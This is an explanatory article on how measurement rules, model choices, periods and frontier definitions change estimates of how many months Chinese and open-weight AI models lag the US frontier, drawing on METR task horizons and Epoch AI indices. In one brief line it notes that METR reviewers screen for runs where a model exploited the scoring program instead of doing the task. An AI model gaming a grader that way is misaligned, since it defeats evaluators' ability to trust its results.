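# How measurement choices change estimates of how many months Chinese AI models trail the US frontier

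## What a task horizon measures and what "months behind" means

Two estimates of how far Chinese and freely downloadable AI models trail the best American ones appeared in May 2026. On 1 May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, published an evaluation that put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the frontier, meaning the best-performing models available at the time. On 29 May, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson published an estimate on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page that put open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, 4 months behind closed ones. Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects data on AI models and their test scores.

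The two figures measure different things, so both can be right. CAISI compared a Chinese model with publicly released US models, partly on non-public tasks. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model from any country with the best closed one, and averaged the result over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Later figures have not settled the size of the gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, gives a range of three to six months that could grow to nine.

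### Evaluators and developers

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research nonprofit that tests how well AI models work on their own, invented the task horizon, the measure that gives the most tangible account of the gap. The fourth important evaluator, alongside CAISI, Epoch AI and METR, is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's counterpart to CAISI. UK AISI also develops Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations, and METR moved its own tests to Inspect in January 2026.

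Four Chinese developers recur in the comparisons. DeepSeek, a start-up, made V4 Pro and the earlier reasoning model R1. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models, including Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) is about that model. Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai, makes the GLM series.

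Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, but the two categories only partly overlap. In Epoch AI's table of models, Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API, meaning that customers send requests to Alibaba's servers and cannot download the model. The same table includes open-weight models from OpenAI (gpt-oss-120b) and Google DeepMind (Gemma 4).

### From timed tasks to a horizon

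A model's task horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts the model will succeed at a given rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the task. The 50% and 80% horizons are named for their success rates. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

METR's original suite, TH1.0, has 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied most of the longer ones, 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take a person from a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research-engineering problems in machine learning that take eight hours each. For the short end, METR wrote 66 single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, which it calls Software Atomic Actions (SWAA). One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell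 script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, after inferring the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to speed up a Python tool for testing trading strategies thirtyfold by writing custom code for a graphics processor. A program scores every task. TH1.1, the enlarged suite that METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks.

METR bases its task lengths on timed human attempts. For the HCAST tasks, it hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, who worked in the same computing environment as the models. It paid bonuses for success and for finishing faster than other participants. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. RE-Bench instead gave people eight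 hours to score as high as they could, and a model succeeds if it matches the average score of those who spent between seven and nine hours. For the SWAA tasks, METR timed its staff in a web application, because the overhead of the usual set-up would have been too large to time a two-second answer accurately.

Kwa and colleagues used over 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours, and researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and the method discards failures when it computes a task's length. If the people who failed would have needed longer, the task is longer than its rating. Kwa and colleagues are therefore less confident in the ratings of long tasks and think they may be too low. The enlarged suite still has this problem, since METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the lengths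 of the other 26 are estimates. In a comparison between countries, the leading model has the longer horizon, so its horizon may depend mostly on estimated task lengths, while the trailing model's depends on tasks that were timed reasonably well.

METR then runs each model on the tasks through a scaffold, which is software that lets the model run commands, read the output and decide what to do next. In the 2025 paper, each model attempted each task about eight times. METR now has each model make six attempts per task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring program instead of doing the task, and each run counts as a success or a failure.

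The last step is the curve. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and they fall roughly in a straight line when the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of task length, so that each doubling takes up the same space. For each model METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve:

P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h50 − log2 t)))

In this formula, t is the length of the task in human time and h50 is the model's 50% horizon in the same unit. The slope b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks lengthen, log2 counts doublings, and exp is the exponential function. The fitting procedure finds the h50 and b that best match the model's record of successes and failures, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones. Kwa and colleagues do not state the base of their logarithm, but another base would rescale b without changing the horizon. When t equals h50, the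 two logarithms cancel, exp(0) is 1, and the probability of success is one half.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6. The formula then predicts success on 65% of attempts at one-hour tasks, 35% at four-hour tasks and 23% at eight-hour tasks. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

h80 = h50 × 2^(−ln 4 / b)

This model's 80% horizon is 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. The slope is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Two models with the same 50% horizon can have different 80% horizons if their slopes differ.

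CAISI's score for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from a similar curve, in which the chance of success also depends on the difference between a model's ability and a task's difficulty. But CAISI infers difficulty from which models solve the task, while METR bases it on how long the task takes people. CAISI's score is in abstract points, and 200 more points triple the odds of solving a given task. METR's result is in minutes and hours, which a reader can understand without knowing any other model's score, but it depends on who did the timing.

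### What a horizon is not

The hours in a two-hour horizon describe how hard the task is, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page on which it publishes its measurements, explains that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The hours also can't be added across separate tasks, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

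The 50% is an average across tasks of similar length, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

An eight-hour horizon is based on the times of people who were new to each task, like a new hire or a freelance contractor, so it does not mean that a machine can take over a working day. People who already know a project can work much faster. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real repair jobs from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

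The tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues checked them for 16 features of messy work, such as a changing environment or a resource that runs out, and found an average of 3.2 per task. Writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each additional feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than expected from task length alone. The suite covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a lag calculated from these horizons is a lag in those three fields.

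METR's current suite also has a ceiling. Since May 2026, METR has marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Its 20 November capability update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

### Lag as a horizontal distance

The lag can be read from a chart that plots performance, measured in hours of task horizon or points on an index, against release date. The frontier rises from left to right, and a Chinese model appears as a dot below it. A horizontal line drawn left from the dot meets the frontier at the matched model, which is the earlier US or closed model of equal performance. The lag is the time between the two models' release dates.

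*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the gap as D − T, where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any proprietary model scored at least as high. By this rule, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which scored 51 points on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, trailed by 3.4 months, the time since GPT-5.4 had reached that level. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, had 60 points. The 3.4-month figure does not measure this 9-point vertical distance, the difference in score at one moment.

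Much confusion in the press comes from mixing the vertical distance (the gap in scores) with the horizontal one (the gap in time). The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (October 2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the best Chinese models trailed by only 3 per cent. The figure compares two scores on LiveBench, a test of questions and puzzles: 81.1 for DeepSeek's best model and 83.4 for Anthropic's. This is a vertical distance, and converting it to months requires knowing when a US model first scored 81.1. Scores also bunch together as models approach a test's maximum, so the percentage gap can shrink while the lag in months stays the same. The same article reported a gap of 15 per cent earlier in 2026 and 9 per cent in May, and bunching may explain some of that fall.

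The same model can look close to the frontier when the gap is measured in time and far from it when the gap is measured in index points. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of a proprietary US model within 93 days on one index, but was 11 to 12 points below the top closed models on the Artificial Analysis index. A few weeks earlier, Tom's Hardware placed it 18 points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index.

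Epoch AI reports both distances for the same models, so its figures are a useful check. It found a lag of 4 months and an average difference of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which statistically combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Epoch likens those 8 points to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, on 7 August 2025 and 23 April 2026. The same 8-point gap therefore corresponds to 4 months by one measure and more than twice that by the other. Much of the discrepancy probably comes from Epoch's rule for deciding when a model has caught up, since a stricter version of that rule gives a lag of 6 months.

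All of these are backward-looking lags, which measure how long ago the US frontier was at the Chinese model's current level. The forward-looking lag is how long Chinese models will take to reach today's US frontier. Until they reach it, we know only that this lag is at least as long as the time since the US got there.

### The choices inside a lag figure

Every lag figure depends on six choices: the conversion rule, the models, the success rate, the tasks, the dates and the running conditions. One example is an estimate that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published in September 2026. Mozilla used METR's task horizons and found open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* from Tom's Hardware.

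Mozilla used a fitted trend to convert task lengths into months, estimating how much later open models reach the task lengths that closed models already handle. Looking for a single matching model instead might have given a different number. Mozilla compared open models with closed ones, so the headline's "China" is an inference from the fact that the best open models are mostly Chinese. The fit probably includes few open models, since METR's log up to 8 May 2026 has only a handful of open-weight models, and the latest Chinese one, Kimi K2 Thinking, dates from November 2025. The estimate uses a 50% success rate and METR's tasks, which are biased towards software.

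METR dates each model to the day its developer first announced it, and Mozilla's data stopped at 1 September. Mozilla's running conditions favoured the open models in one respect, because it compared models as hosted services, on hardware that few people who download models own. On Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below it.

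## Turning scores into months: the rules and what each one gives

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and METR estimated its 50% time horizon on TH1.0 at 58 minutes. No US model has a horizon of exactly 58 minutes, so the lag depends on the rule used to pick the date when the US frontier was at that level. Four rules applied to the same published scores give lags of between 4.5 and 8.4 months.

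Kimi K2 Thinking is the obvious test case because CAISI found it to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, and METR's log to May 2026 has no later Chinese model. The calculation has to use TH1.0 because TH1.1 has no Chinese models, as the forum user louismegatron pointed out in *louismegatron's shortform*.

The table gives selected TH1.0 horizons. Each US model in it set a new record when it came out.

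| Release | Model | Country | 50% horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | US | 5 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 (November version) | US | 9 |
| June 2024 | Qwen2-72B | China | 2 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US | 19 |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | US | 22 |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | China | 5 |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | US | 30 |
| December 2024 | o1 | US | 41 |
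| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | China | 18 |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | 56 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | US | 94 |
| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | China | 32 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | US | 109 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | US | 138 |
| 6 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China | 58 |
| 19 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | US | 173 |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | US | 289 |

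These horizons are rounded to whole minutes. The rounding doesn't affect the order of Kimi K2 Thinking and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because Kimi's unrounded horizon is between 1 and 3 minutes longer. It could affect the result for Qwen2.5-72B, whose horizon rounds to 5 minutes. METR's more exact figure for GPT-4 is 5.4 minutes, so Qwen's unrounded horizon could be above or below it. If it is below, the first US model at Qwen's level came out 18 months earlier. If it is above, the gap is only 10 months.

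### Matching to a dated US model

The simplest rule, first-to-cross (yaroslavvb's D − T), matches a Chinese model to the first US model that scored at least as high. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 58 minutes, so its match is o3, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls just short at 56 minutes. Kimi K2 Thinking was released 204 days after o3, a lag of 6.7 months (at 30.4 days to the month).

A second rule matches the Chinese model to the US record-setter with the nearest score, whether above or below. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score is 2 minutes away and o3's is 36 minutes away, so the match is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It came out 255 days earlier, which makes the lag 8.4 months.

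Interpolation uses both neighbours. It assumes that the frontier climbed steadily from one record to the next, and it estimates the day on which the climb passed the Chinese model's level:

T = T0 + (T1 − T0) × (log S − log S0) / (log S1 − log S0)

Here S is the Chinese model's horizon, S0 and T0 are the horizon and release date of the US record just below it, and S1 and T1 are those of the US record just above. The Chinese model's 58 minutes is about 7% of the way from 56 minutes to 94 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to three and a half of the 51 days between the two US releases. The frontier therefore passed 58 minutes around 27 February 2025, and the lag is 8.3 months. Using a linear scale would move the date by less than a day.

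No US company released a 58-minute model on 27 February, of course. Interpolation buys a smoother answer at the price of an imaginary model.

### Why two minutes can be worth almost two months

The 51 days between the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 account for the whole difference between 8.4 and 6.7 months. The US record rises only when someone releases a better model, and o3 raised it from 56 minutes to 94 in one step. Under the first-to-cross rule, a Chinese model released on 6 November 2025 would therefore have a lag of 6.7 months with any horizon from 57 to 94 minutes, but 8.4 months with a horizon of 56 minutes.

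The US model that first-to-cross picks as the match can be considerably stronger than the Chinese one. For example, o3's horizon is 62% longer than Kimi K2 Thinking's. First-to-cross is therefore best read as a lower limit on the lag, and the date of the last US record below the Chinese score gives an upper limit.

The estimated lag also jumps under the nearest-score rule, but at a different score. The midpoint between 56 and 94 minutes is 75, so a Chinese model at 74 minutes would match Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one at 76 would match o3. Under interpolation, the estimate changes gradually with the score.

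Two minutes is also less than METR's own figures have moved. When METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the TH1.0 tasks in Inspect instead of Vivaria, its older in-house software, the horizon came out at 59 minutes rather than 56, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. In *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 54 minutes. With 59 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have been the first US model past 58, and the first-to-cross lag would jump from 6.7 to 8.4 months. The interpolated lag would go from 8.3 to 8.5. (A fair rerun would include Kimi K2 Thinking, whose horizon might shift too.)

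The small number of tasks partly explains such movements. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours, so a few results can shift any horizon near an hour. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by one of the original study's main authors, says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Kimi K2 Thinking is less than 4% above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet the first-to-cross rule turns that difference into 51 days, which is a good reason not to use the rule alone when a score falls next to a step.

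### Converting a ratio with the doubling time

A different approach does without a matched model. It takes the ratio between the leader's horizon and the Chinese model's, counts how many doublings the ratio contains, and multiplies by the doubling time, the time in which the frontier's horizon doubles:

lag = doubling time × log2(leader's horizon / Chinese model's horizon)

On 6 November 2025, GPT-5 led with 138 minutes. Dividing that by 58 gives a ratio of 2.38, which is 1.25 doublings. The doubling time is harder to settle because METR has three estimates for TH1.0, depending on the year the trend begins.

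| Start of the trend | Doubling time (days) | Lag by the formula (months) | Lag with GPT-5's age added (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 8.0 | 11.0 |
| 2023 | 165 | 6.8 | 9.8 |
| 2024 | 109 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

The formula gives only the time the frontier needs, at its usual speed, to climb from 58 minutes to 138. GPT-5 reached 138 minutes on 7 August, 91 days before Kimi K2 Thinking appeared. The last column adds those 3 months to estimate how long before Kimi K2 Thinking's release the frontier stood at 58 minutes.

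The release record provides a check on the doubling-time estimates. Interpolation puts the frontier at 58 minutes around 27 February, and it reached 138 minutes on 7 August, so the climb took 5.3 months. The 109-day doubling time gives 4.5 months, which is too short, and the other two doubling times give estimates that are too long. Adding GPT-5's age of 3 months to the actual climb gives 8.3 months, which necessarily matches the interpolation result. The 8.0 months in the table's first row is close to this only by coincidence, because it overestimates the climb by 2.7 months but leaves out the 3 months of GPT-5's age.

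The formula's result can also change for reasons unrelated to the Chinese model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 289 minutes, 18 days after Kimi K2 Thinking came out. Taking it as the leader raises the ratio to 2.3 doublings and the lag from 4.5 months to 8.3, even with the shortest doubling time. The three matching rules would give the same answers as before, because the date when the frontier passed 58 minutes would not change.

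An error in the leader's horizon also changes the estimated lag. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026. The fitting procedure penalised steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow. This tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak models. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The TH1.0 figures used here predate the correction, so the ratio between GPT-5's horizon and Kimi K2 Thinking's may be somewhat too large. If GPT-5's horizon were 10% lower and Kimi K2 Thinking's the same, the lag at a 109-day doubling time would shrink by about half a month.

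Still, the doubling-time rule is sometimes the only one available. If an evaluator has tested the current leader and a Chinese model on a new set of tasks but no older US models, there are no earlier US scores to match. The result should then come with the doubling time and the leader's age, because either can change the estimate by months.

### Looking back and looking forward

The figures so far are backward-looking. A forward-looking lag starts from a US model and counts the time until a Chinese model matches its score. GPT-5 reached 138 minutes on 7 August 2025. On 6 November, 91 days later, the best Chinese model METR had measured was at 58 minutes, so the forward-looking lag from GPT-5 was more than 3 months. This is a minimum because the wait had not ended, whereas the backward-looking 8.3 months is a completed wait, so the difference between them doesn't show that China was catching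 up faster than before.

Older US models give more useful minimums. By the same date, o3's level of 94 minutes had gone unmatched for 204 days, so the forward-looking lag from o3 was more than 6.7 months. The first-to-cross rule also gives 6.7 months as Kimi K2 Thinking's lag behind o3. That figure is the full lag at the 58-minute level but only a minimum at the 94-minute level, which Kimi K2 Thinking did not reach.

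METR's log gives no date at which a Chinese model passed 94 minutes, so any exact forward-looking figure on this suite is a forecast.

### Averaging over score levels

A lucky score or a single step in the frontier can distort the lag estimated for one model. One remedy is to divide the scale into levels, find the first US model and the first Chinese model to reach each level, and average the time between them across levels.

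Kimi K2 Thinking raised the Chinese record in the table from 32 minutes to 58, which makes 26 new levels if each minute is one level. US models had first reached these levels at three different times:

- The nine levels from 33 to 41 minutes fell to o1 in early December 2024, about 11 months before Kimi K2 Thinking.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet was first to the 15 levels from 42 to 56 minutes, 8.4 months before.
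- The levels of 57 and 58 minutes belong to o3, with a wait of 6.7 months.

The average is 9.2 months, longer than any of the matching rules gave for Kimi K2 Thinking's own score. Spacing the levels by equal ratios instead of equal minutes raises it to 9.4. The average is longer because it includes levels that US models had passed long before and that no Chinese model in the table had reached since DeepSeek-R1-0528 in May.

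Edwards and Emberson instead averaged the lag over days to get their 4-month figure. The lag grows by a day every day between Chinese releases, and then it drops. Under the first-to-cross rule, DeepSeek-R1-0528 was 5.7 months behind the matched model, o1, when it came out. It was still the best Chinese model in the table on 5 November, and the lag had grown to 11 months. Kimi K2 Thinking reduced the lag to 6.7 months the next day. Press reports on a Chinese release will usually give the lag on the release day, when it is at a low point.

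The lag is harder to measure for levels that no Chinese model has reached yet. From the start of 2025 to 6 November, US models were first to reach the 97 levels from 42 to 138 minutes. Chinese models had matched 17 of them, after an average of 8.2 months. The lags for the other 80 have no end date, and the easiest option is to leave them out.

Leaving out the levels that Chinese models have not yet matched makes the lag look too short, especially for recent periods. Suppose Chinese models match half of all levels after 4 months and the other half after 12, so the true average lag is 8 months. Of the levels that US models reached six months ago, only the faster half has been matched. Averaging over matched levels therefore gives 4 months for that period and 8 months for periods more than a year back. A chart of these averages would show the gap closing even though it had not changed.

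Two methods avoid this problem. The first is to date each wait by the Chinese model that ended it, so that slow levels count once a Chinese model reaches them. This gives a sound backward-looking lag, and it produced the 9.2 months above. The second is to include levels that no Chinese model has reached, counting the wait so far as a minimum, as medical statisticians do with patients who are still alive at the end of a trial. This method is better for the forward-looking question, but METR's data include so few Chinese models that the result would be very uncertain.

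### Who gets tested

Any rule based on the first model to reach a level favours the side with more models in the test, partly because of chance. Every measured horizon is a little too high or too low, and the first model to reach a level is often one whose horizon was measured too high.

Suppose a country has five equally good models, and each measured horizon has an independent random error of about 15%. The highest of the five measurements will be 19% too high on average, which equals 27 days of progress at a doubling time of 109 days. A country with only one tested model gets no such increase, so it would appear almost a month further behind even with no difference in ability.

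The larger effect comes from untested models. METR cautions readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, because its capacity is limited. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* points to one model missing from METR's log, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, released on 25 July 2025. It scores 145.26 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Kimi K2 Thinking scores 145.05, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty of either score. If the Qwen model's task horizon had also been 58 minutes, China would have reached that level 104 days earlier than METR's data show, and the first-to-cross lag would be 3.3 months instead of 6.7. Its actual horizon is unknown, and a model can do well on an index of many benchmarks but poorly on long software tasks.

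A missing US model can instead make the measured lag too short. If some untested US model had reached 58 minutes before o3 did, the true first-to-cross lag would be longer than 6.7 months.

### The same rules on broader indices

The Artificial Analysis index calculation in which GLM-5.2 trailed by 3.4 months also uses the first-to-cross rule, but it covers a much larger set of models and compares open-weight models with proprietary ones. Of the 324 open models that yaroslavvb had tracked by 17 June 2026, 23 set a new high score among open models. The lags for those 23 range from 2.2 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro against Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 9.8 months (DeepSeek-V3 against Claude 3 Opus).

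DeepSeek-V3 also appears in METR's table, where its score of 18 minutes matches that of the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, giving a lag of about 6 months. The rule and the model are the same in both cases, so the difference of almost 4 months comes from the tests. The estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ even more, from 2.2 months here to about 8 in the US government's evaluation, which used different tasks and a different rule.

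Applying even a mechanical rule like first-to-cross takes some judgement. Models from 2023 and 2024 score so low on the index's current, difficult benchmarks that their order is mostly noise. As a result, a small model called Solar Mini ranked first among the open models of early 2024, ahead of plainly stronger ones, and yaroslavvb removed it by hand.

The remaining rule fits one trend line to the US record-setters and another to the Chinese ones, and measures the horizontal distance between the lines. If the US line is G points above the Chinese line on a given date, the two kinds of lag are:

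backward-looking lag = G / (US points gained per month)

forward-looking lag = G / (Chinese points gained per month)

If the gap is 6 points and the US line rises 15 points a year while the Chinese line rises 12, the backward-looking lag is 4.8 months and the forward-looking lag is 6 months. The two lags are equal only if the lines are parallel.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated several of these lags for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. On the Artificial Analysis index, the nearest models by score are Claude Fable 5 above it and Claude Opus 4.8 below it. On the ECI, they are GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex, though Kimi K3's score there was preliminary.

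| Rule | Kimi K3's lag on the Artificial Analysis index (months) | Kimi K3's lag on the ECI (months) |
|---|---|---|
| First US model at or above | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| Nearest score | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| Interpolation | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Trend lines | 2.9 | 6.1 |

The order is much the same as for Kimi K2 Thinking, with first-to-cross giving the shortest lag. The trend lines give the longest, because Kimi K3 was better than earlier Chinese models suggested it would be. scaling01 prefers the trend lines because they treat both countries alike and show whether the gap is growing, but admits that they would hide a real break in the trend. One strong model isn't enough to show whether there was a break, so until more Chinese models follow, the interpolated lag better describes Kimi K3 and the trend lag better describes Chinese models in general.

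The fitted lines also give a forward-looking lag. The Chinese line reaches an ECI of 161, scaling01's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 March 2027. Mythos Preview came out on 7 April 2026, so the lag is 11 months, with a range of 8.7 to 14.4. That range includes the uncertainty in the Chinese line but not in the score of 161, which scaling01 converted from Anthropic's own version of the index and estimated to be between 158 and 166.

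## Choosing which models to compare

The two estimates from May 2026, CAISI's 8 months and Epoch AI's 4 months, have no Chinese model in common. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table behind Epoch AI's figure lists V4 Pro without a score, so the average depends on DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6.

A lag can be measured between Chinese and US models, between open-weight and closed models, or between a single named model and the frontier. These comparisons can give very different lags on the same day, even with the same index and the same rule, but news reports often treat them as the same comparison.

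### A named model and its country

A named model's lag equals its country's lag only if no better model from that country is already out. DeepSeek-V3.1 came out on 21 August 2025 and scored 138.53 on the ECI, according to an Epoch AI table with data to December 2025. Under the first-to-cross rule, its match is OpenAI's o1, released 8.1 months earlier. But Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, released four weeks before DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 145.26, and its match is o3. China as a whole was therefore 4.2 months behind on 21 August, just over half the lag calculated from DeepSeek-V3.1.

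Leaving out the best Chinese model can only make the estimated lag too long, because that model sets the country's lag and every other Chinese model is at least as far behind.

One name can also cover several models. The December table lists one score, 136.51, for both the December 2024 and March 2025 versions of DeepSeek-V3. At that score, the December 2024 version trailed o1 by nine days. An earlier Epoch AI table, published in October 2025, lists the versions separately and gives the December 2024 version 132.34. At that score, it is matched with o1-preview instead, and the lag is 3.5 months.

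### Three estimates on one index

Epoch AI has published three average lags on the ECI. Each has a different combination of models, period and rule.

| Estimate | Trailing group | Lag (months) | Period | Average taken over | When a model counts as caught up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Open-weight, any country | 3 | January 2023 to October 2025 | Score levels | The difference in scores is not statistically significant |
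| Data to December 2025 | Chinese | 7 | Since 2023 | Days | The scores are within 1 point |
| May 2026 | Open-weight, any country | 4 | 1 January to 28 May 2026 | Days | It beats the earlier leader in at least 5% of resampled data sets |

The October figure is 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag for Chinese models ranged from 4 to 14 months.

In the table, Chinese models are twice as far behind as open-weight models. Taken at face value, that would be strange, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI itself writes that the gap between the countries closely resembles the gap between open and closed models.

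### Where the difference comes from

The December table lists each model's score, release date, country and type of access, which is enough to run both comparisons under one rule. The lags below use first-to-cross, without the one-point allowance. They cover the period from 7 May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 became the first Chinese model within a point of GPT-4, to 17 December 2025.

| Comparison | All days (months) | Days from 19 September 2024 (months) | Score levels above GPT-4 (months) |
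|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese against US | 7.3 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Open-weight against closed | 6.0 | 4.7 | 4.0 |

The 7.3 months in the first cell is close to the published 7. This is partly luck, because the individual lags range from nine days to 18 months, a wider spread than the published one.

The choice of period changes the average lag the most. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, far ahead of any other model, and DeepSeek-V2 matched it almost 14 months later. No better Chinese model appeared until Qwen2.5-72B on 19 September 2024, by which time the lag had grown to 18 months. The 135 days between those two Chinese releases make up less than a quarter of the period but contribute half of the total lag. Starting the period on 19 September lowers the average by 2.6 months.

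Non-Chinese open models account for 1.3 months when averaged over all days, but for nothing from 19 September 2024 onwards. Their whole effect comes from the 58 days before that date. Meta released Llama 3.1-405B on 23 July, and the French company Mistral released the slightly stronger Mistral Large 2 a day later. Both match GPT-4o, which was then about ten weeks old, while the best Chinese model was still matched with GPT-4. Epoch AI rated the Llama model level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

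Including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b does not change the estimated gap, because it scored 139.64 in August 2025, when Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking was already at 145.26. Microsoft's Phi-4 was the best open-weight model for two weeks in December 2024, but it is matched to the same model as the Chinese model it displaced.

Averaging over score levels instead of days shortens the estimated lag by another 0.4 months for Chinese models and 0.7 months for open-weight models, because long waits count for more in a daily average.

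These effects can't be added up, because the early period and the Llama model involve some of the same days. The lowest figure in the table, 4.0 months, is half a month above the October estimate of 3.5. The remaining difference probably comes from the October estimate's statistical allowance, older scores and slightly different period. Most of the difference between 3 months and 7 therefore has little to do with whether the trailing models are Chinese or open-weight.

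### When the two categories coincide

Epoch AI's 4-month figure for open-weight models also applies to Chinese models, because the best open-weight model was Chinese on every day included in the average between January and May 2026. The only closed Chinese model to overtake it was Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, for about a week in early April, and using that model instead would not have changed which US model it was matched with.

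First-to-cross gives a lag of 7.0 months for both groups over the same days, one month more than Epoch AI's stricter calculation and three months more than its headline figure. The headline figure is so much lower because Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as level with an earlier leader if it wins in at least 5% of resamples of the benchmark results, with the index refitted each time. A model with few benchmark results has a more uncertain score, so it passes this test more easily, which can shorten the measured lag.

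The published figures are not evidence that Chinese models have been catching up, although comparing the 7-month gap since 2023 with the 4-month gap for 2026 would suggest it. Under first-to-cross, the average gap rose from 4.7 months between September 2024 and December 2025 to 7.0 months in early 2026. This is weak evidence that the gap widened, because the two periods use different editions of the index.

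The two categories could separate again if a US company released the best open-weight model, or if Chinese developers kept their best models closed.

### What counts as the frontier

A comparison must also define which US models count as the frontier. It could include only the models that most customers can use, every model on general sale, or restricted models as well. The main restricted model in these comparisons is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026.

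CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with publicly released models. METR says its page covers public models, but the page includes an early version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI includes only models with enough public benchmark results to compute a score. It warns that its estimate may understate the true gap because leading closed developers don't always release their best models.

The three definitions can be compared using the May 2026 table and scaling01's estimate of 161 for Mythos Preview, which has no score in the table. OpenAI's more expensive Pro models represent models that are on sale but few customers use.

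| US frontier, January to May 2026 | Average gap (ECI points) | Average first-to-cross lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Without Pro models | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| All models with a score in the table | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| With Mythos Preview added | 8.8 | 7.0 |

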